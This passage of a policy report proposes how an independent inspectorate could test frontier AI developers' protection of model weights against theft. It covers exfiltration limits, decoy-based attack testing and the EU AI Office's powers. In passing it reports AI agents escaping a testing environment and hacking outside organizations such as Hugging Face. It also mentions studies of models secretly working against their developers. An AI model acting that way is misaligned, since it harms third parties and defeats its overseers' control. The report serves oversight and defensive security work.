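OpenAI's first agreements, signed on November 16, are much narrower. Apollo Research will place six people at OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR will study bad behavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyze the inner workings of models during training. None of the four is assigned to check whether someone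 could steal the weights.

OpenAI says assessors can see some of the internal resources its researchers use, including source code and unfinished versions of models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But they cannot read the company's internal Slack messages and can speak only to certain people, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, from the newsletter thezvi. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired argued that these conditions would make it easy for the company to hide things. The researchers may have a grievance, but the published terms partly support their argument.

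Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable, and Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. However, Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. That rule would restrict an inspector of weight security, because an engineer's remark, for example that everyone shares one password, may be the most useful evidence the inspector gets.

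The evaluators' independence also varies. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire declined. That refusal is mildly reassuring, but an inspector should not be a company that the developer might buy. Goodfire's main audience will be OpenAI's own researchers, so its role is closer to a contractor's than an independent inspector's.

Embedded evaluators could inspect weight security if the developer expanded their task to include it, gave them access to its security staff and could not end the arrangement after an unfavorable report. Their access would also need limits, because each additional person who can copy the weights is someone a spy could bribe.

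### Can an inspector manage without the experts?

Most of the people who understand AI systems best work for developers, developers' paid evaluators or agencies that use the models. Critics of a separate inspector can argue that it would have to accept whatever the developer told it, as some APHIS inspectors had to do at CDC laboratories, and that this might be worse than having a knowledgeable inspector with a conflict of interest.

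IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap*, a news agency summary of an India Narrative analysis, warns that the government will depend on companies' assurances until it can assess advanced AI itself. Private auditors are also in short supply. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) argue in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that Illinois's audit law "describes a profession that does not exist".

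The objection is weaker for weight security than for AI safety in general. Deciding whether a model is secretly deceptive takes rare skills, but banks, cloud companies and the military have for years needed people who can check whether too many employees can copy a large file, whether a data center's doors lock, and whether anyone reviews the access records. An inspector would still need AI engineers to explain how a developer moves weights between thousands of chips, and to notice if the developer's account leaves something out. A few such engineers on the permanent staff would probably be enough, because so few companies need inspecting.

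The shortage of experts is therefore a reason to borrow them from agencies with conflicts of interest, but not to put those agencies in charge. Similarly, the need for CDC scientists' expertise was a reason to borrow them for inspections of CDC's own laboratories, but not to let CDC run those inspections.

### Rules for a workable inspectorate

The following rules are proposals based on the select agent program's experience.

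The lead inspector should come from a body that holds no secret weights, has no duty to promote AI and has no contract with the developer for the inspection. CISA could fill this role if Congress gave it the power, and so could a new regulator. The same body should lead inspections at Los Alamos and anywhere else the government holds weights. Congress should give it authority over all frontier weights, whoever holds them. Otherwise it could end up like CDC, which cannot inspect some of APHIS's laboratories without APHIS.

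The lead's own staff should be able to judge every part of the inspection. Specialists from the Department of Energy or the intelligence agencies could join visits to private developers and give written advice, but should not sign the findings. At their own department's sites, they should answer questions as hosts and not serve on the inspection team.

Developers can pay for inspections as long as they don't control the money. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already charges fees to the companies it regulates. An AI inspectorate could do the same, using a formula set in law, and use the fees to hire private auditors. It would assign an auditor to each developer for a fixed term, perhaps three years, and only the inspectorate could end the contract early or choose the next auditor. A critical report would then have little effect on the auditor's chance of keeping the work. Developers could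 complain to the inspectorate about an incompetent auditor.

Recusal rules should cover the jobs inspectors held before and the jobs they take afterward. California's bar on assigning people who worked on the same subject at the company in the previous 12 months is a sensible start. An inspectorate could add a rule that California dropped, which made inspectors wait 12 months before joining a company they had inspected. Inspectors who used to work at an AI company may also hold its shares for years after they leave, so they should sell them or not inspect that company. Waiting periods much longer than 12 months would shrink an already small pool of qualified people.

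These safeguards will not work if nobody checks that they are followed, as APHIS showed when it overlooked its agreement with CDC. An official outside the scheduling office should compare each proposed team with a register of who holds weights, who has worked where and who pays whom. The inspection should not start until that official has signed the comparison, and a second check afterwards should confirm who attended. Any exemption or change to the conflict rules should be published with a reason.

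GAO or an inspector general should then review these records every year. Six developers with two inspections each would mean only 12 teams to check, so the reviewers could examine every team rather than a sample.

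## How should an inspection of weight security be carried out?

Inspectors should spend most of their time testing whether someone could take the weights out. They also need to confirm that every copy is where the developer's list says it is, but this proves little about security. Inspectors would need a stated level of security to test against, permission to attack the defenses using harmless decoy files, and the right to return when the weights move. The European Commission has had some of these powers since August 2026 and has begun with written questions.

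The proposals in this section are based on the select agent program's failures. Some checks are easier for weights than for pathogens and others are nearly impossible, so each proposal differs in some way from laboratory practice.

### The level of security to test for

Inspectors first need to know which attackers the weights should be safe from, because defenses that stop a criminal gang may not stop an intelligence agency. The usual scale is the five security levels defined in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) summarizes each level by the attacks it can probably stop. The RAND report also identifies 38 distinct ways to attack weights and estimates which attackers could use each, according to a summary of the same name by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive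 co-wrote the report.

| Level | Attacks the system can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professionals, with moderate effort or no particular target |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable institutions |

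In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) drafted a standard for the top level, SL5. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, years to work and up to $1 billion. The draft would keep weights in "enclaves", isolated groups of machines that run only approved code, inside a network with no outside connection. It concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, so that developers could reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo has proposed a national effort to reach SL5.

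It is too early to inspect for SL5. Thiergart and colleagues report that current AI chips lack some of the protections the draft requires, so every developer would probably fail, and a regulator could not tell from the result which one was worst.

Anthropic's public claim has been more modest. Under the policy quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a model that needs Anthropic's "ASL-3" security must be highly protected against most attackers. These include criminal groups, corporate spies and Anthropic's own employees, but only those state programs that use broad, untargeted techniques. This standard corresponds roughly to SL3. Anthropic expected to need protection from state-level theft later, especially if AI progress accelerated dramatically. The evaluation gave the policy 10 percent on whether it set measurable thresholds for containment, because Anthropic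 only vaguely estimated the resources it would devote. An inspector would have similar trouble deciding whether a company was "highly protected".

A regulator should therefore set a minimum security level for each class of model and write specific controls for it, so that inspectors do more than check whether a developer follows its own plan. Writing those controls would be expensive, because the levels are defined by attackers' abilities, which keep improving. The required level for a model should be able to fall as well as rise, because a model becomes less worth stealing once developers release better ones. Models differ in this way from pathogens such as anthrax, which stays about as dangerous from one year to the next.

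The SL5 draft would repeat an old mistake of the program by having the developer's own chief security officer or site security manager accredit each secure site. Inspectors could use that accreditation as evidence of what the developer believes, but they should examine the site themselves.

### What the European Commission can already check

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers that sign it to protect their models and physical infrastructure with "an adequate level of cybersecurity", according to ASIS, an association of security professionals. The protection must last for the model's whole life and prevent unauthorized access, release or theft. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that the measures depend on a specified "Security Goal" but include blocking unauthorized network access, protecting unreleased weights and guarding against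 insiders.

The European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models on August 2, 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, told Euractiv that the security questions in these requests were mainly about how developers prevent people or AI from stealing a model (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

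It is unclear how many companies received the security questions. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported that more than 30 companies had received requests about safety, security and training. Euractiv and Mondaq instead give that number for the questions about copyright and training data, and report only that some of the most advanced developers received the security questions. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, names OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients. Both had volunteered documents about AI agents hacking outside organizations, which the AI Office judged insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act covers those incidents.

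Written questions are a weak test, because a company can honestly describe a safeguard that doesn't work. If a developer's answers are insufficient, the European Commission's *Article 92* allows the Commission itself to evaluate the model. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows it to demand access to the weights, the computers that host them and anything else the developer's employees can reach. According to Mondaq, the maximum fine for obstructing an evaluation is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

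Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a*, the AI Office also has a new power to enter business premises, question staff, copy records and seal rooms. But this power applies only to certain AI systems, such as a chatbot whose maker also built the underlying model, and only to premises inside the EU, so it wouldn't cover a developer's data center in the United States. The text of the power to demand access to a model has no such geographical limit, so that power is probably the closest the Commission has to a power to inspect weight security. A developer could still argue that a power to evaluate models doesn't extend to testing the security of its buildings and networks.

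American audits offer less official scrutiny than this. The Illinois law and the White House accord both rely on auditors whom the developers choose.

### Listing copies and watching the exits

An inspection should start with a list of every authorized copy of the weights, including backups, versions saved during training and copies held by cloud companies. Without this list, nobody can know which machines need protection. But a thief can copy a file and leave the original untouched, so a complete list doesn't rule out theft, just as a full freezer of vials doesn't rule out the theft of a pathogen.

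Defenders have one advantage because a thief has to take nearly all of a model's weights to get a working model. In this respect, weights are more like toxins than living pathogens. Inspectors can measure how much of a toxin remains, but for weights they have to measure the data that leaves.

The time needed to send the weights out is their size divided by the rate at which data can leave. Suppose a model's weights take up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits.

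| Outgoing limit | Time to send one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days |
| 100 kilobits per second | 2.5 years |

A strict limit gives the developer time to notice a theft and stop it. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* has the same aim and proposes a scheme for moving from SL3 toward SL4 by stretching the time a secret theft takes from minutes or hours to days or years. The SL5 draft calls for a physical limit at the edge of each enclave, which would hold even if other defenses failed.

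Inspectors should test the limit by trying to send out a decoy file the same size as the weights. They should also look for other exits, because the limit applies to all exits combined. Two exits at 1 megabit per second each would cut the 93 days to about 46, and a thief who also compressed the weights to a quarter of their size would need less than 12. Under the SL5 draft, larger transfers between enclaves would travel on encrypted drives. Counting these drives is useful because a missing drive is a real loss.

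The logs need a similar test. An inspector could try to open a decoy from an account that should not be able to read the weights, then check whether the logs record the attempt and whether anyone responds. Logs that nobody reads would help an investigator after a theft but would not prevent one.

Strict limits can disrupt ordinary work, because developers routinely move weights between data centers. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their limits might make it infeasible to train one model across several distant sites. Inspectors could accept a higher limit for a model that needs only SL3 protection.

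### Finding copies that nobody listed

The smallpox vials found in 2014 were in a room that no inspector had reason to open. An unlisted copy of model weights could similarly be on an engineer's laptop, in an old backup or in a contractor's cloud account. *Security*, a talk on data centers and model weights published by the research group FAR.AI, mentions that researchers' own hardware and laptops still sometimes hold weights.

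An inspector should therefore start from the developer's equipment and then compare what is there with the list. Purchase records and cloud bills show which storage exists. Training records show which versions of a model the company saved, and access logs show which machines read them. The inspector can then have the developer search all that storage for very large files and for known fingerprints, which are short codes computed from a file's contents. Fingerprints miss any copy that someone has encrypted, compressed or trained further, so the inspector should also check unexplained large files that match no fingerprint.

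The search should be automatic and cover every machine. If 10 of a company's 5,000 laptops held weights, a random check of 100 laptops would have only an 18 percent chance of finding any of them, and inspectors would need to check about 1,300 to have a 95 percent chance. Searching every laptop raises privacy problems, but the software can report only the files that match, so that no one reads the rest.

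Inspectors should be as skeptical of claims that weights were deleted as of claims that a pathogen was inactivated. The Army's laboratory shipped anthrax bacteria it believed were dead, and a developer might similarly throw out a drive that still holds weights. Inspectors could try to recover data from a sample of retired drives. The developer's incident form should also include specific questions about failed deletions and unlisted copies. GAO found in 2016 that the select agent program's reporting forms did not require laboratories to identify incomplete inactivation, which was a key reason nobody knew how often it happened.

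Before the first inspection, developers could have 30 days to declare forgotten copies of weights without penalty, much as the White House in 2014 urged agencies to search their own buildings. This would excuse some past carelessness, but it would give an engineer with weights on a laptop a reason to report them.

None of this would find a copy of the weights that has already left the company. The thief's computer could be anywhere and the inspector has no right to search it, so the best evidence is the record of what data left the company.

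### Reading the plan and attacking the system

Inspectors should read the developer's security plan first. This takes little effort and can reveal that the developer forgot a whole category of attack, such as bribery. But the plan only describes what should happen, and Sandia's interviews for the select agent program suggested that most workers did not know what their laboratory's plans required.

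Authorized adversarial testing, in which specialists attack the defenses with the owner's permission, can show that a safeguard fails even though every document describes it correctly. AI inspectors can do this better than laboratory inspectors. The select agent program could hardly let a team practice stealing anthrax, but a security tester can try to steal a decoy file that has the size and format of real weights but is useless to a thief.

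A failed test attack proves less than a successful one. The attacker described in the SL5 draft has about 1,000 people working for years, and two years of their work would be roughly 1,700 times as much as ten testers could do in six weeks. Testing alone can therefore give reasonable assurance at SL2 or SL3, but not at SL5. At the higher levels, inspectors have to rely more on examining the design, for example by checking whether any physical connection could carry the weights out quickly.

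Testers need written permission that names the systems they may attack, and someone at the developer who can stop them immediately. If they use AI agents, they also need extra limits, because developers would probably not invite back an inspector whose tools attacked a third party's computers. Bot Mutiny recounts that in 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations.

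These tests are expensive and could interrupt a training run. A sensible compromise is to attack the most important safeguards every year and check the rest through interviews and samples.

### Would two teams reach the same result?

Laboratories complained that select agent inspectors applied different standards from one another and treated personal preferences as rules. Inspectors of AI weight security could reduce both problems by following a common protocol that lists the controls and the evidence needed for each. They would cite a numbered requirement for every finding and put other suggestions in a separate document headed "advice", with no deadline or penalty.

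Developers would learn a fixed protocol and prepare for the test. Inspectors should therefore keep perhaps a fifth of their time for whatever looks wrong during the inspection, and the inspectorate should be able to turn urgent advice into a requirement within weeks. The EU's word "adequate" won't go out of date as a fixed protocol could, but two inspectors could easily interpret it differently.

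For controls that call for judgement, two inspectors should each record a rating before discussing it. A second team should also repeat some inspections without seeing the first team's results. For example, two teams could visit one developer within the same two weeks and rate the same 20 controls.

| | Team B: met | Team B: not met |
|---|---|---|
| Team A: met | 14 | 2 |
| Team A: not met | 2 | 2 |

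The teams agree on 16 of the 20 controls, a raw agreement of 80 percent. But some of that would happen by chance, because each team passed 80 percent of the controls. Two teams that handed out passes at random at that rate would both pass a control 64 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and both fail it 4 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.2), so they would agree on 68 percent. A standard statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

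κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. These teams achieved a little over a third of the agreement possible beyond chance. Of the six controls that at least one team marked as failed, both teams marked only two as failed, so the developer's list of problems depended heavily on which team visited.

A low kappa may mean that the requirement is vague, that one team lacks skill, or that the teams saw different evidence, so it can't be used to tell which team was right. If the teams agree on how many accounts can read the weights but not on whether access is "limited to those who need it", the inspectorate should rewrite the second requirement. If they disagree about a plain count, the inspectorate should retrain the inspectors. A high kappa doesn't prove that the teams were accurate, because two teams using the same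 protocol can overlook the same flaw.

Twenty controls are also too few for a firm conclusion. The 95 percent confidence interval for a kappa of 0.375 runs from about −0.2 to 0.9. Pooling 120 controls from six developers would narrow it to between 0.15 and 0.60 if the pattern of answers stayed the same. Kappa can also be misleading when nearly every control passes. If both teams passed 18 controls and each failed a different one of the other two, they would agree on 90 percent of the controls, yet kappa would be slightly below zero. The inspectorate should look at percent agreement, kappa and the controls on which the teams disagree.

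With twelve inspections a year, repeating three would increase the work by a quarter. The select agent program, with 230 registered laboratories, could have collected far more comparisons with a smaller proportional increase in work.

### When inspectors should return

A select agent certificate lasts up to three years. A developer that completed a new flagship model every six months would produce six in that time, and could move each of them to new machines. The program aims to issue inspection reports within 30 business days, or about six weeks, but a thief could send out a terabyte in 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second.

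The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is better suited to this pace. Developers that sign it must update their risk report on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, and also when a model's capabilities change materially or after a serious incident or near miss. The code's examples of reasons to update do not include moving the weights to another site, which can quickly change the risk of theft.

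An AI inspectorate could combine a routine inspection every six months with extra inspections after particular events. The deadlines in this table are proposals.

| Event | What the developer does | When inspectors act |
|---|---|---|
| A new model reaches the threshold for a higher security level | Reports the result within two days | Before wider use inside the company or release |
| Weights will move to a new data center, cloud company or government body | Gives 30 days' notice | Before the weights arrive |
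| The developer adds an exit or raises an outgoing limit | Gives notice before the change | Test within 10 business days |
| The developer suspects a theft, or finds an unlisted copy | Reports within 24 hours | On site within five days |
| The number of people with access rises by a quarter, or the company changes owners | Reports within a week | Review of access within 30 days |

Select agent laboratories seek approval for each change, but an AI developer changes its systems too often to do the same, so only a new site or a higher security level would need an inspection beforehand. Even those inspections could delay a release, which gives managers a reason to describe a large change as a small one. The events that trigger an inspection should therefore be facts an inspector can check later, such as the number of accounts.

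The EU's code gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the removal of weights, after they learn of their model's involvement in it. This is much stronger than the Illinois rule, which covers a theft only if it leads to death or injury. But the code's deadline applies when the model's "involvement" led to the breach, so on a strict reading it might not cover a spy who simply copied the file.

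If inspectors find an open route by which the weights could leave, they should tell the security chief before leaving the building and confirm it in writing within a day. Quick findings will sometimes be wrong, so this notice should be provisional. The full report can take the usual six weeks. Data centers and chips take years to design, so inspectors should review the plans before anything is built, when changes are still cheap.

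### What to publish

The regulator should see everything and publish results that don't help an attacker. Under the EU's code, the AI Office already receives risk reports without redactions, except where national security law requires redactions, and the public gets a summary that omits details that would weaken security or reveal commercial secrets.

For each inspection, the inspectorate could publish the date, the security level it tested, whether the developer passed, and how many serious findings remained open after their deadline. It would wait to publish until the developer had fixed the problems or 90 days had passed, so that publishing a failing grade did not attract thieves. It would not disclose which control had failed.

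Reporting results anonymously is harder here than in the select agent program, which could combine 230 laboratories into a table without identifying any of them. With six developers, almost any statistic would identify a company. The inspectorate might as well name the developers and control the risk by choosing when to publish and how much detail to include. The delay would mean that customers and the public learn of a weakness up to three months late. If a developer missed the 90-day deadline, its failure would be published while the weakness was still open. That is a risk, but without the deadline a company could keep bad results private by never fixing the weaknesses.

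### Staff and their access

If each inspection takes six people three weeks on site and another three weeks to prepare and write up, it uses 36 person-weeks. Twelve inspections and three repeats a year would then need 540 person-weeks, or about 12 full-time staff. If inspections triggered by particular events doubled the load, the inspectorate would need about 25. The team would need specialists in networks, buildings, personnel checks and AI systems, and nobody should rate a control outside their field. According to Agence Europe, the European AI Office had 40 of its 140 staff working on AI safety before its enforcement powers began, but AI safety covers much more than weight theft.

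A spy could recruit any inspector, so inspectors should work in pairs, use computers that stay on the site, and undergo the same background checks as staff with similar access. The SL5 draft would require its highest level of vetting, and a second person present, for anyone entering the most sensitive areas without an escort. Inspectors rarely need access to the real weights, since decoys and access records are usually enough. The developer's engineers can type the commands while inspectors watch.

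The Commission may require a developer to switch off logging of the Commission's access to a model where this is necessary for a sound and confidential evaluation. This power is useful because a developer that could watch the evaluation might adjust the model to pass. But switching off the logs would also remove the evidence if a dishonest evaluator copied the weights. A third party could instead keep a sealed log and open it only if someone suspected a leak. The rules that grant this power also require the Commission's outside experts to maintain security protocols, and allow the Commission to dismiss those who do not.

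Inspectors will also learn secrets that limits on file transfers cannot protect. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the five-level approach to the methods and know-how behind AI systems. It identifies 44 ways to attack them and warns that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of this knowledge. An AI inspector could memorize a valuable training method, whereas a laboratory inspector cannot obtain Ebola virus by reading a freezer list. Inspectors should therefore see only the systems they are testing, and a waiting period before they join a competitor matters more than it does in biology.

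The inspectorate's files would be another target, because together they would describe the weaknesses of every leading developer. The inspectorate should store each company's findings separately, on machines with no internet connection, and delete the technical details once they are no longer needed. The Commission may face a larger version of this problem, because it is building its own secure environments for testing the most advanced models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). If it copied weights into these environments, someone outside the Commission would have to inspect how it protected the weights.
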